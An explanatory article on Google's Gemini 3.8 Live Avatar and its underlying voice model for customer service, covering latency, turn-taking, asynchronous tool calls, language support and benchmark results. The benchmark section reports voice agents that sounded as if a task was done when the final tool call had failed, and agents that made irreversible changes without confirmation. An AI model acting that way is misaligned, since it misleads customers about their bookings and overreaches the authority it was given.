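# Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Avatar for enterprise customer service

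## What did Google launch?

Live Avatar is a Google feature that gives a company's AI voice agent a face. A customer on a support page talks to a human-looking figure, which answers aloud with lip movements and expressions that software generates in real time. Google released the feature on 24 September 2026 to subscribers of Gemini Enterprise, its AI offering for companies. The voice comes from Gemini 3.8 Live, a model for spoken conversation that Google had released nine days earlier.

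### What happens when a customer talks to it

Gemini 3.8 Live is a speech-to-speech model. When a hotel guest checks in by talking to a screen, for example, the model processes the sound of the guest's voice directly and replies in audio. Older voice assistants used one program to turn speech into text, a language model to write a reply, and a third program to read the reply aloud. A reviewer at the blog Android Police, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How Believable is Google's New 'Live Avatar' Capability?* (2026), argues that dropping the text stage saves time and keeps information that a transcript loses, such as hesitation or annoyance in the voice.

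To check in a guest rather than just talk to one, the hotel needs an agent, which is a program that combines a model with a task and access to other software. The model uses that software through tool calls. It outputs a structured request, such as one to find the booking under a given surname. The hotel's own software runs the request and returns the result, which the model uses in its next reply. Google's Japanese-language guide for developers, *Gemini の機能を構成する*, describes this process and suggests tool calls for jobs like checking a database or sending an email. The model never accesses the booking system directly, so the hotel's developers control what it can do to a reservation by choosing which requests to accept.

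The guest notices latency, the delay between the end of their turn and the start of the agent's visible or audible answer. Google bills for the conversation in tokens, the small units into which a model divides text, audio and video.

The avatar is the figure on the screen. Companies can choose a ready-made character from Google's library, called a preset avatar, or create a custom avatar from a reference image they supply. At launch, Google offered custom avatars only to companies it had approved.

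### The announcement

Google research scientist Shuo-yiin Chang and software engineer CJ Zheng described Live Avatar as bringing "near real-time visual presence" to Gemini's conversations in *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar* (2026). "Near" is accurate because the avatar's lips can't move until there is speech to match.

*Google's new Gemini Live Avatars* (McNeal, 2026), an article on the technology site Android Authority, quotes Google as promising "precise lip-syncing, natural expressions, and fluid turn-taking". Lip-syncing means matching mouth movements to speech sounds in both timing and shape, and turn-taking means managing who speaks when. But "precise" and "fluid" are marketing terms, and a buyer would want to know how many milliseconds the lips lag behind the voice and how often the avatar talks over a customer.

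Google intends the avatars for uses including customer service, virtual reception desks and staff training, according to The News International's *Google gives Gemini Live a face with new talking AI avatars* (2026). A company can customize its avatar's clothing, for instance by adding a logo to the uniform. Google embeds SynthID, its imperceptible watermark, in both the audio and video.

Google's documentation covers a wider range of uses. Developers use the Gemini Live API to stream audio, images and text to a Live model and receive its output. Its reference page, *Gemini Live API overview*, lists uses for voice and video agents that range from shopping assistants and game characters to brand ambassadors modelled on consenting employees. It suggests modest roles in sensitive fields, with healthcare guides helping with buildings and logistics and banking agents sorting everyday requests.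 The page does not propose that avatars diagnose patients or approve loans.

Google says that Live Avatar covers 97 languages and adapts its lips and expressions when the conversation switches between them, with no loss of video quality. The News International gives the same figure for Gemini 3.8 Live, the underlying speech model. But Google's API overview still lists 24 supported languages. That page also covers an older model, so the lower figure may be out of date, or Google may be applying a stricter standard there. A company that needs Swahili or Icelandic should test the language before promising support for it.

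Live Avatar supports asynchronous tool calls, which run in the background while the conversation continues. With an ordinary tool call, the customer can be left waiting in silence while the company's software looks something up. The capability predates the avatar. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* listed it for the Live API as a public preview, Google's label for features that may still change.

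### The hotel and the language switch

McNeal illustrates the background calls with hotel check-in. A guest asks the avatar to check them in and keeps talking about other things while the agent handles the booking. The example is reasonable because most of the delay at a hotel desk is spent waiting for a computer. The task is harder than it looks, because the agent has to return to the check-in at a sensible moment and must not tell the guest the room is ready before the booking system confirms it. The avatar also has to keep moving during the lookup, because freezing would reveal the wait that the background call is meant to hide.

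gen-ai.news' *Gemini 3.8 Live with Live Avatar gives Google's AI a face* (2026) describes a Google demonstration in which an avatar speaks English and Japanese, with lip movements that stay consistent across the two. The pairing is a decent test because the languages use different mouth shapes. English speakers put the tongue between the teeth for "th" and the lower lip against the upper teeth for "f" and "v". Standard Japanese has no "th", and its speakers make the nearest sound to "f" with both lips. If the software had learned only English mouth shapes, the avatar's lips would visibly mismatch the Japanese audio.

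Google says the switch happens without "visual drift", which gen-ai.news explains as a worsening match between mouth and sound. In video generation, the term more often means that the face slowly changes or the image loses quality. An avatar's face could change over ten minutes even if its lip-sync stayed perfect, and a short clip would be unlikely to show this.

A staged demonstration can show that the system produced a given result at least once. It also gives a fair idea of how the avatar looks and sounds at its best, which helps a company decide whether it wants an avatar on its website at all. But it can't show how often the system succeeds, because even if an agent botched every third check-in, its makers would have plenty of good takes to choose from. Viewers also don't learn how the agent handles a noisy lobby or a guest who gives the wrong booking number unless the demonstration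 includes those situations.

### The models before it

Google had been selling its voice technology for some time before it added an avatar. In December 2025 it updated Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio ("native audio" is Google's term for handling sound directly). In *The latest AI news we announced in December*, the company advertised that the model conversed more smoothly and followed instructions better. Google put the model into both its consumer products and its developer tools.

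Gemini 3.1 Flash Live followed in March 2026. Customer service was by then one of the targets. Verizon and The Home Depot were already testing the technology in customer interactions, according to eWeek's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*. The new model could also follow a train of thought for twice as long as its predecessor, which matters for support calls, where the detail that solves the problem may have come up several minutes earlier.

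Google released Gemini 3.8 Live on 15 September 2026, along with Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, which reasons while it speaks and is meant for harder tasks. The News International reports that Extended Thinking beat two rival voice models, GPT-Live-1 Astra and Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0, on several benchmarks and cost less to use. Those results are for Extended Thinking, not Live Avatar, and they don't measure the quality of the avatar's face.

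In Google's API overview, the avatar is the only feature listed for Gemini 3.8 Live that isn't also listed for the 2.5 Flash model. The overview lists native audio, transcripts, detection of when someone is speaking, replies that adapt to the speaker's tone, control over when the model speaks up, and tool use for both. The two models could still differ greatly in the quality of these shared features.

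### Which Gemini?

Google uses the name Gemini for so many products that some of the coverage confused them. The News International treated the avatar as part of the Gemini 3.8 Live release. Gen-ai.news called it an update to Gemini Live, which is the consumer app's voice mode rather than the model that businesses build on.

Live Avatar requires a subscription to Gemini Enterprise, according to both McNeal and gen-ai.news. Businesses use Gemini Enterprise to run AI agents and connect them to their own information. In November 2026, for example, connections to several outside data services, including Airtable, became generally available, according to Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Updates & Release Notes*.

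Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is the part of Gemini Enterprise that developers build on. It launched under that name on 22 April 2026 and absorbed Vertex AI, Google's existing cloud service for machine learning, so older guides that mention Vertex AI are referring to this platform. Google announces changes to the Live API in the platform's release notes. A developer has to build an avatar agent through the API, though a manager who hears that the company "has Gemini Enterprise" may expect to find an avatar ready to use in a menu.

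Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience, Google's package of shopping and support agents, is a separate product. The launch reports mention only Gemini Enterprise, although the package seems a natural fit for a customer service avatar.

The consumer Gemini app did not get Live Avatar, but it has its own avatar feature. Adults with a paid Google AI plan can record their face and voice and appear in videos they generate, according to Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps*. Google Vids, the company's video editor for workplaces, also has avatars, and Google (2026) gave them more expressive speech and a new set of default characters in June. Both tools produce finished videos, which can't answer questions. LiveAvatar, written as one word, is another company's product. Developers can connect it to the Gemini Live API so that Gemini supplies the speech and LiveAvatar draws the face.

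### How the press took it

Three technology sites used the word "creepy" in their coverage of the avatars within a day. Slashdot was first, with a sarcastic reference to Google's "not-creepy-at-all video". Several hours later, on the day after the launch, TechRadar published *Google's creepy new Gemini Live Avatars* (Hale, 2026), and Engadget published *Google adds creepy avatars to Gemini 3.8 live's agents* (Dent, 2026) within half an hour of it. The repetition suggests that the discomfort was not one writer's quirk, but these are journalists' first impressions of a promotional video. Customers who need help, for example with a lost suitcase, may care much less about the face or may mind it more.

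McNeal's article was friendlier, suggesting that people who hate talking to AI support bots might change their minds once the bots have a Live Avatar. That is the commercial bet, and it assumes that people dislike support bots partly because they seem impersonal, which a face might help with. If people dislike the bots because they fail to fix problems, better lip-sync won't help much.

The Android Police reviewer tried Gemini's voice without an avatar. The conversation was fast, and Gemini handled several changes of language within one sentence. Yet "at no point did it feel like talking to another human being". The reviewer wrote that such conversations feel, at best, like talking to a phone representative or tech support. That is a damning verdict on Gemini as a companion, but it is close to a recommendation for a customer service product, which needs to sound like a competent phone representative.

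### Availability since September

Google's API overview lists Gemini 3.8 Live as "generally available", Google's term for ready for production use, and includes Live Avatar among the model's features. The label applies to the model as a whole. Custom avatars were still not open to everyone, and Live Avatar remained a business product.

Live Avatar seems to have changed little during the autumn. Releasebot's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Updates & Release Notes* reproduces Google's platform updates from 19 October to 16 November, which include new models and many security fixes but nothing about Live Avatar.

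The bigger change came on 2 December, when *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* (Li and Crew, 2026) announced a faster speech model. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live* (McNeal, 2026) calls it the successor to Gemini 3.8 Live, which was then eleven weeks old. The full text of Google's post, carried in Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes*, gives the wait before the first sound as 0.39 seconds, compared with more than a second for Gemini 3.8 Live. That is a large difference for an agent meant to pass for a conversational partner.

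Companies with a Live Avatar could not simply switch to Gemini 4 Live, however. Google offered it to developers as a preview and told enterprises that it was "coming soon". Li and Crew do not mention avatars, and the "real-time visual responses" they promise are product comparisons and step-by-step instructions on the screen in Google Search. In early December 2026, a company that wanted Google's generated face therefore still had to use the older, slower voice. Li and Crew also write "Gemini for business" where the September coverage had "Gemini Enterprise", a name that Google was still using in its release notes on 20 November. It is unclear whether this is a rebranding or loose wording.

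## How does Gemini 3.8 Live hold a conversation?

*Introducing Gemini 3.8 Live and 3.8 Live Extended Thinking* (Ouyang and Jaganathan, 2026) describes Google's two speech models as "built for natural conversation". For a conversation to feel natural, a voice agent has to give a sensible reply and start it at the right moment. Gemini 3.8 Live works directly on the sound of the customer's voice, which helps with the reply, but it still relies heavily on measuring silence for the timing.

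### From three programs to one

Engineers call the older arrangement of three programs a cascade, and each program adds a delay. When a hotel guest says, "I'd like to check in, the name's Reid," the speech recognizer can't finalize "Reid" until the guest has said it. The language model then needs time to write at least an opening phrase, and the voice synthesizer can't start speaking until it has that phrase. As an illustration, if the system waits 300 milliseconds to confirm that the guest has finished, and the three programs then take 200, 400 and 200 milliseconds, the guest waits 1.1 seconds. A good cascade shortens the wait by overlapping the stages.

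A speech-to-speech model removes the handovers between programs, but the agent still has to wait at the end of the guest's turn and compute a good answer, and these steps can take a while. Li and Crew give a delay of over a second for Gemini 3.8 Live, about as long as the imaginary cascade's, so the design alone doesn't make an agent fast.

Google has tried to keep reasoning from delaying replies. It describes Gemini 3.8 Live as using "interleaved reasoning", which means the model alternates between reasoning and producing output instead of finishing all its reasoning first. Developers can't adjust how much Gemini 3.8 Live reasons, but with Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking they can choose a low, medium or high level, and the reasoning runs in the background during the conversation.

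The stronger argument for speech-to-speech models is that a transcript loses tone and timing. If the agent offers a room next to the lift and the guest says "fine", the transcript is the same whether the guest sounded pleased or fed up. It also omits a long pause before "yes", which may be the only sign that the guest didn't understand the question. A speech-to-speech model receives both the tone and the pause. According to Google's *Build real-time conversational agents with Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, the predecessor of Gemini 3.8 Live was already better than the 2.5 model at recognizing pitch and pace. A model may still misinterpret what it hears, for example by taking a guest who is tired after a night flight to be annoyed.

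There is also a halfway design, which a 2025 edition of Google's *Live API capabilities guide* lists as "half-cascade". The model takes in sound directly, but a separate synthesizer produces its speech. It can pick up the guest's hesitation but has less control over how its answer sounds.

Google still supports cascades. On 22 September 2026, a week after Gemini 3.8 Live came out, it released a new voice synthesizer that it recommends for "real-time voice agent cascades". A month earlier it had released a speech recognizer, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, that accepts a list of up to 1,000 special terms, such as a hotel's room types and the names of nearby streets. A cascade also produces text between the stages, so a business can check a sentence and block it before the customer hears it.

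Developers can also get transcripts of both sides from Gemini 3.8 Live, but the model works from the audio, so it may misinterpret a surname that the transcript gets right. This makes a failed call harder to investigate than in a cascade, where the language model works only from the transcript.

### Whose turn is it?

People take turns very quickly in conversation. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) measured how long speakers of ten languages took to answer yes-or-no questions. The average gap was about 200 milliseconds, ranging from almost nothing in Japanese to nearly half a second in Danish. Listeners can answer this fast because they predict where a sentence will end and prepare their answer before it does.

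Gemini 3.8 Live's delay of more than a second is at least five times the human average, and Gemini 4 Live's 0.39 seconds is about twice that average. The comparison is rough because the human average comes from yes-or-no questions, which are easy to answer, and Google does not say in its announcement when it starts timing the delay. If it starts only after the software has decided that the customer has finished speaking, the customer waits longer than the reported time.

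The Live API finds the beginning and end of each turn with voice activity detection, software that tells speech from silence and other sounds. Detection runs continuously unless the developer turns it off. GeminiEx's *Gemini.Types.Live.AutomaticActivityDetection*, a reference page for an independent programming library, defines two timing settings, the amount of speech needed to start a turn and the amount of silence needed to end it.

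Sample settings in *Configure language and voice*, from Google Cloud, Google's division that sells computing services to companies, use 20 milliseconds of speech and 100 milliseconds of silence. A guest reading out a booking number often pauses for longer than 100 milliseconds between groups of digits, so the agent may start talking before the guest has finished. The developer could raise the silence setting to 700 milliseconds, but this would delay every answer by 0.6 seconds, even for simple questions like "What time is breakfast?"

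Developers can also adjust how readily the software treats speech as finished. Google Cloud's sample uses the "low" option, which should prevent some of the early interruptions. None of these settings accounts for meaning, whereas a human receptionist would wait after "seven four two" because booking numbers are longer than that.

For a noisy lobby, a developer may prefer to turn automatic detection off. The company's own software then has to signal when the customer starts and stops speaking, for example when a guest presses and releases a "talk" button. A button is clumsy for an agent with a face, but background noise can't trigger it. Developers also have to handle muted microphones. If audio stops arriving for more than a second, their software should signal the server to process any audio it is still holding.

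Customers can interrupt the agent at any time. When the detector picks up speech during a reply, Google's server stops generating the reply and discards the rest, according to Google's current *Live API capabilities guide*. The server also notifies the company's software, which has to stop playback and clear any queued audio. If the developer forgets this step, the customer hears the agent keep talking after the model has stopped.

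When a customer interrupts, the server keeps in the conversation's history only what it has already sent. But the customer may not have heard all of it, because audio can arrive faster than the device plays it. Suppose the server has sent "You're in room 412, and the pool is closed today", and a hotel guest interrupts after "412". The history may still include the pool closure, so the agent may later respond as if the guest knows about it.

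People at a hotel desk also talk to each other, and an agent that answered every remark would annoy them. Google's Proactive Audio feature lets the model stay silent when speech doesn't concern it. Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* gives the example of an assistant instructed to join in only when the topic is Italian cooking. The model stays silent when one person says they love cooking and another says they prefer French food, but it answers when someone asks how to make a pizza. Voice activity detection could not make that distinction, because all three remarks are speech.

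Google Cloud says that Gemini 3.8 Live includes Proactive Audio without any setup, although Google's developer guide still describes a switch for it. The feature is supposed to stop background chatter from interrupting the agent and help the model tell a real interruption from an "umm". It also means the agent will sometimes ignore a guest who was talking to it. A caller can say "hello?" and try again, but a guest at a screen may find the silence stranger because the figure still looks attentive.

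### Continuous sound, occasional pictures

The Live API takes in sound at 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements per second, and returns the agent's voice at 24 kHz. Digital audio can capture frequencies up to half its sampling rate, so the model receives sound up to 8 kHz and the customer hears sound up to 12 kHz. The 8 kHz range is enough for understanding speech and about twice that of a traditional phone line. Google's software converts audio that arrives at other rates, but it can't restore frequencies that a phone line has removed. The agent may therefore still confuse "s" and "f", which differ mainly in the higher frequencies, when a caller spells out a surname.

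The model gets far less from the camera. It receives still images, at most one per second. Firebase's *Capabilities of the Live API*, a guide from Google's platform for app developers, recommends images of 768 by 768 pixels.

One image per second is fine for something that stays still, such as a damaged suitcase or an error message on a screen, but poor for following movement. A gesture that lasts half a second has a 50% chance of being captured. If a guest answers a question by shaking their head, the model may receive one picture of a slightly turned face or miss the movement entirely. At this rate, it can't follow sign language or match lip movements to sound to work out which of two guests is speaking.

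Image size matters for documents. A passport's photo page has two lines of 44 machine-readable characters at the bottom. If the page fills half the width of a 768-pixel image, each character is less than nine pixels wide, so even slight blur could make it hard to read. The guest would do better to hold the passport closer and keep it still for a second or two.

Gemini 3.8 Live also can't be prompted to speak by what the camera shows. Google introduced this ability, which it calls proactive video, with Gemini 4 Live, according to the announcement reproduced by Releasebot. A hotel that wants its avatar to greet people as they walk up would therefore need another trigger, such as a motion sensor.

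### Checking in a guest

The check-in example from the launch depends on an asynchronous tool call, also known as a non-blocking call. With a function that the hotel's developers might name "check_in", the process would go like this:

1. At the start of the session, the developers' software declares the function to the model. The declaration includes the function's name, a description of what it does, and the details it needs, such as a surname and a booking number.
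2. The guest asks to check in and gives those details. The model issues a tool call that contains the function's name, the details and an ID number.
3. The hotel's software starts the check-in. Meanwhile the guest asks about breakfast, and the agent answers.
4. The booking system finishes, and the hotel's software sends the result to the model with the same ID.
5. The agent tells the guest that the room is ready.

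Developers have to declare every function at the start of a conversation, so they can't add a spa-booking function halfway through. Google Cloud also doesn't let them combine their own functions with Google's built-in search tool in the same setup. So if the guest asks for a good restaurant nearby, the agent can't search the web unless the developers supply their own search function.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Google Cloud's *Asynchronous function calling with Gemini Live API*, a guide that predates Gemini 3.8 Live, warns developers not to let the main part of their program wait for a slow task. If it waits ten seconds for a booking system, the whole connection freezes. The model may be able to keep talking, but the program can't deliver the speech while it waits.

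Google Cloud also recommends reassuring the customer during the wait. In its flight-booking example, the company's software sends the model a text message telling it to repeat "I'm booking your ticket now, please wait." This helps because customers who hear nothing tend to say "hello?" or "are you there?", which can cause the model to issue the same call again. The text message may not always arrive at the ideal moment, because the API's live input channel prioritizes speed over strict ordering.

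When the result comes back, the developers can choose how the model should handle it:

| Setting | What happens if the check-in finishes while the guest is asking about breakfast |
| --- | --- |
| SILENT | The agent answers the question and doesn't mention the room until the guest asks. |
| WHEN_IDLE | The agent answers the question and then says that the room is ready. |
| INTERRUPT | The agent says at once that the room is ready and skips the question. |

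WHEN_IDLE is the obvious choice for a check-in. Google Cloud advises developers to keep INTERRUPT for critical alerts, and in its flight example the customer never gets an answer to the question they just asked. With SILENT, the model may still announce the result, so Google Cloud suggests explicitly instructing it to say nothing.

Gemini 3.8 Live uses non-blocking calls by default, but developers can also choose blocking calls, where the model waits for the result before it responds. The older Gemini 3.1 Flash Live supports only blocking calls. Extended Thinking supports only non-blocking calls and lacks the three settings in the table. It also requires developers to check a separate status signal to see whether the model is still working, because the model may keep reasoning after a turn ends.

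Non-blocking calls are not always better. In *Gemini Live speaks twice after a tool call*, a thread on the forum of LiveKit, which makes tools for real-time audio and video, a developer asked how to make the calls synchronous. The reply was that Gemini 2.5 Live handled calls in the background and could therefore speak again once the result arrived. Speaking twice makes sense for a check-in that takes ten seconds, but for a lookup that takes a fifth of a second, it makes the agent sound confused and a blocking call would be simpler.

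### If the guest has second thoughts

Background calls also give the customer time to change the request. Suppose the guest asks for a double room, then asks for a twin instead while the booking system is still working. The model can issue a second call, but the first one is still running. Without further precautions, the hotel may assign the guest two rooms. The results may also come back in the wrong order, and the agent may end up confirming the double.

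A common safeguard against duplicate calls could make this worse. Google Cloud says there is a small chance that the model will issue a duplicate call before the first one has finished, and suggests that the company's software ignore the duplicate if the task allows it. In its example, the software treats a call as a duplicate if an earlier call to the same function is still pending. If the hotel's developers copied that rule exactly, their software would ignore the request for a twin room as a repeat of the request for a double. To avoid this, it would need to compare the details of the two calls as well as the function names.

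When a customer interrupts, Google's server discards any pending tool calls and sends their ID numbers to the hotel's software. This doesn't undo anything already done in the hotel's booking system. If that system has already assigned a room, the room stays assigned, and the agent may continue as if it hadn't been. The hotel's software has to check how far each cancelled call got, then either reverse it or tell the model that it went through.

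Google Cloud describes tool execution as "completely independent of chat turns", which suggests that a check-in already running in the background would survive an interruption, but the rule about discarding pending calls suggests that it might not. Developers should test this before launch, for instance by interrupting the agent while it is saying "I'm checking you in now".

The hotel can avoid much of the trouble by separating the room search from the room assignment. The agent could search for available rooms in the background as often as the guest likes, since searching doesn't change anything. Once the guest chooses a room, the agent would read the choice back, ask the guest to confirm it and assign the room with a single blocking call. The guest couldn't talk with the agent during that call, but it should be short.

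### Ninety-seven languages or 24?

Gemini 3.8 Live chooses the language automatically, so a guest doesn't need to pick one from a menu. Google says that developers can't set the language with a language code. They can, however, write instructions that restrict the agent to certain languages. A hotel whose night staff speak only English and Spanish might do this, because the agent could otherwise speak Korean with a guest and then transfer the guest to staff who don't speak it.

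Automatic language detection has the least evidence when the customer says only a word or two. "OK", "no" and "taxi" are each used in many languages, and a surname may suggest a language that the customer doesn't speak. Developers can reduce the risk of switching to the wrong language by telling the agent to stay in the current one until the customer has said a full sentence in another.

Customers can also change language mid-conversation. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* already advertises this for the older model, with no configuration required.

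The number of languages is harder to establish. Google gave 97 at launch, but its Cloud overview still listed 24 in November 2026. The lower figure is probably left over from Gemini 2.5 Flash, since it was already in a December 2025 version of the overview, nine months before Google released Gemini 3.8 Live. The figure of 97 is in line with more recent models, as Google advertised "more than 90 languages" for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in March 2026.

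Some doubt remains because Google did not change the language count when it later revised the overview to add Gemini 3.8 Live and avatars. That could be deliberate, but Google's documentation is inconsistent elsewhere too. For example, Google Cloud's sample code for choosing a voice still includes a code for US English, even though the developer guide rules out setting the language that way.

The lower number comes from a Google Cloud list of 24 regional varieties, which covers only 23 languages because US and Indian English are separate entries. The only Arabic on the list is Egyptian, the only Portuguese is Brazilian, and Mandarin is missing. A model with 97 languages would very likely speak Mandarin, which is another reason to think that the list is old.

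In either case, "supported" is a weak commitment. It implies that the model can understand the language and reply in it, but doesn't set a maximum error rate or guarantee that the agent will take down a Tamil surname as accurately as an English one. The shorter list is firmer in one respect, because it names each variety, which a company can cite if something goes wrong. A company that depends on a language not on that list should ask Google to confirm in writing that both the speech model and the avatar support it. It should also run its own tests in which native speakers read out names, dates and booking numbers, because an agent can converse fluently and still get these details wrong.

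## How reliably does the model complete a customer's request?

Gemini 3.8 Live usually completes simple requests but often fails at complicated ones. When people asked it to book an appointment or order food, it took the right final action in 94.6% of calls. In a harder test with simulated customers, who might want an exchange and an address correction in the same call, it succeeded 30.1% of the time. Both figures are from the early December 2026 *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models.

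Google's documentation lists Live Avatar under Gemini 3.8 Live, so that model's scores matter most to a company that wants to use the avatar. Most of the scores Google advertised at launch are for a related model, Extended Thinking.

### How a test call works

The harder test is τ-Voice ("tau-voice"), which comes mainly from Sierra, a company that sells customer service agents. It has 278 tasks, of which 114 are for a retailer, 114 for a telecom company and 50 for an airline (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026). A language model plays a customer with a goal, such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle and correcting an address, and writes each line as the conversation unfolds. A voice synthesizer reads the lines aloud, and other software adds street noise, coughs and the sound quality of a phone line. The agent has tools and a document with the company's rules.

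When the call ends, the software compares the company's database with the correct result. If the agent exchanged the puzzle but didn't update the address, the call counts as a failure, even if it was pleasant. The software also checks whether the agent told the customer what they needed to know.

Ray and colleagues score the conversation itself separately. In one simulated call, an older Gemini model started talking before the customer finished their first sentence. A minute later, the customer interrupted to say "Jigsaw first", and the model stayed silent for five seconds. It then replied to a remark the customer had made to someone else.

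Ray and colleagues could compare speech with text because the tasks also exist in written form. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. The three voice models they tested, from OpenAI, Google and xAI, completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with noise, accents and interruptions. Google's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio, had the smallest drop under the harder conditions, scoring 17% below its clean-audio result compared with 24–28% for the others, and accents hardly affected it.

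Many of the failures were mundane. The plain-language summary of *τ-Voice* mentions agents that misspelled a customer's name during an identity check or made an irreversible change without asking for confirmation. If a misspelled name causes the identity check to fail, the agent can't do anything else the customer wants. Ray and colleagues reviewed 91 failed calls and attributed 79–90% of the failures to the agent. Some of the others were caused by the test itself, so the scores somewhat understate what the agents can do.

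### Google's launch results

*Google's new speech model Gemini 3.8 Live supports real-time reasoning* (Wheatley, 2026) lists the results that Google announced on 15 September. Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the design of most of the tests.

| Test | What the model does | Size | Result at launch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ-Voice | Resolves retail, telecom and airline requests | 278 tasks, or 150 in version 2.0 | Extended Thinking: 68.6% |
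| τ-Voice-banking | Resolves requests to a fictional bank | 97 tasks, 698 documents | Extended Thinking: 35.1% |
| Big Bench Audio | Answers spoken reasoning questions | 1,000 questions | Extended Thinking: 97.7% |
| Speech to Speech Index | (Combines four other scores) | Four equal parts | Extended Thinking: 82.6 out of 100 |
| Speech Agent Arena | Talks to people, who compare it with another model | 35 scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Live: second place |
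| EVA-Bench | Handles requests in three business fields | 213 scenarios | Gemini 3.8 Live: first place |

The index, which Wheatley calls the Speech to Speech Quality Index, is a plain average of Big Bench Audio, τ-Voice and two measures from the arena: how much people like talking to the model and how often it completes their task. Averaging makes the two Gemini models look more alike than they are. In early December, Extended Thinking scored 79.1 on the index and Gemini 3.8 Live scored 76.0, although Extended Thinking completed more than twice as many τ-Voice tasks.

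### Why 30% in one test and 95% in another?

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) describes a test in which paid, screened participants each talk through the same scenario with two anonymous models and choose the one they prefer. Fifteen of the 35 scenarios require tool calls, such as booking a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30 or ordering two pizzas and a side for under $45. Artificial Analysis counts a success if the model made the right final tool call with the right details. It ignores mistakes that didn't affect the result and excludes conversations in which the participant strayed from the task.

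Arena tasks are therefore much shorter than τ-Voice tasks. A τ-Voice task can require the model to verify a customer's identity and check whether a policy allows an exchange, while ordering a pizza requires neither. At a hotel, asking for a late checkout is like an arena task, while moving one night of a discounted three-night booking and splitting the bill between two guests is closer to τ-Voice.

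Poor conversational skills don't seem to explain the 30.1%. Artificial Analysis also runs part of Full Duplex Bench, which tests whether a model waits through pauses, takes its turn promptly, responds to interruptions and keeps talking when the listener says "mm-hmm". Gemini 3.8 Live scored 96.1%, up from 44.0% for the December 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio. Extended Thinking scored lower, at 91.9%, but it did far better on τ-Voice.

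The more likely explanation is reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, the predecessor, scored 37.7% on τ-Voice at its high reasoning setting and 26.2% at its minimal one. Sierra's *τ-voice* attributes a 29-percentage-point rise in the best score over about two months to a reasoning voice model from xAI. Developers can't increase the reasoning in Gemini 3.8 Live. Google DeepMind's *Live dialogue* recommends this model for "efficient high-volume deployments" and Extended Thinking for complex tasks.

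Gemini 3.8 Live came second in Artificial Analysis's arena, which measures callers' preferences with Elo ratings. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, at its minimal setting, came first but completed only about 74% of its tasks. Artificial Analysis notes that some conversations sounded as though the model had done what the caller wanted when the final tool call had failed. This kind of failure is especially bad for a hotel, because the guest ends the call happy and finds out later that there is no booking. Gemini 3.8 Live is a big improvement, since it completes about 95% of the same tasks and callers like it almost as much.

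### Good at puzzles, bad at banking

Extended Thinking answered 97.7% of the questions in Big Bench Audio but completed only 35.1% of the banking tasks. In a typical Big Bench Audio question, the listener hears directions to take ten steps, turn around, take four steps, then six more, and turn around again, and must say whether following them leads back to the start (it does). Other questions involve counting objects, checking whether an argument is valid, and working out who is telling the truth. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes the questions as spoken versions of ones from Big Bench Hard, a written test of advanced reasoning.

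Each question contains everything the model needs, and the model answers once. The best model now scores 99.8%, so the test is also becoming too easy to separate good models. Three of the four question types have only two possible answers, so random guessing would get at least 37.5% of the test right. Extended Thinking scored lower than that on banking, where random guessing would score close to zero.

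In a banking task, the model first has to work out what the customer wants, then find the relevant rules among 698 documents about accounts, cards and payments. It may need to ask the customer for more information to tell which rule applies. Then it has to make exactly the right changes in the right order. An early mistake can make all the later steps wrong, and a model that usually gets each step right can still fail most tasks. For example, if a task had ten steps and the model got each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole task only 35% of the time. Steps in real tasks aren't independent, so the actual rate could be different.

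Speech is probably a small part of the problem, because text models also struggle with banking requests. Qwen3.8 Max has the best score that Artificial Analysis lists for the written version of the test, at 51.3%. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* lists 38.1% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, only three points above Extended Thinking's spoken score. A better microphone or a quieter lobby would therefore not help much with requests like these, but clearer and shorter policy documents might.

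Wheatley's list has no banking score for Gemini 3.8 Live. Given its τ-Voice result, it would be surprising if it matched Extended Thinking.

### What 35.1% would mean over 1,000 calls

Extended Thinking completed 34 of 97 banking tasks in a single run, or about 35%. At that rate, an agent would complete about 350 of 1,000 calls just like those tasks. Because the test had so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 45%, or from 260 to 450 completed calls.

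A real bank would also get many easier calls. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 callers had requests as simple as the arena's bookings and orders, where Extended Thinking succeeds 86% of the time, and the other 300 had requests as hard as the banking tasks. The agent would then complete about 707 calls, twice as many as if all the requests were that hard. Because the result depends so heavily on the mix of easy and hard calls, a company can't estimate its own completion rate without sorting a sample of its past calls by difficulty.

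A failed task also counts the same in the score whether the agent gives up without changing anything or closes the wrong account. In a real call centre, a human could take over when the agent gives up, and the customer would lose a few minutes. Closing the wrong account could cost the bank far more than the agent saves. A company should therefore look at what happens in the failed calls as well as how many there are.

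The model's results in a real call centre could also be worse than in the test. All 97 tasks are in English, and the simulated customers follow their instructions. Real customers may misremember dates, leave out an important detail or hang up.

### Can it do the same task twice?

A company also needs an agent that completes the same request every time, because customers depend on that consistency. An agent with a 70% chance of completing a given task has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 34% chance of succeeding all three times.

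*EVA-Bench* (2026), from the workplace software company ServiceNow, separately scores accuracy and the customer's experience of the conversation. Software plays the customer in 213 scenarios, each run more than once. According to *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), which presents a competing test, EVA-Bench checks the final state of the database and whether the agent stuck to the facts and spoke them correctly.

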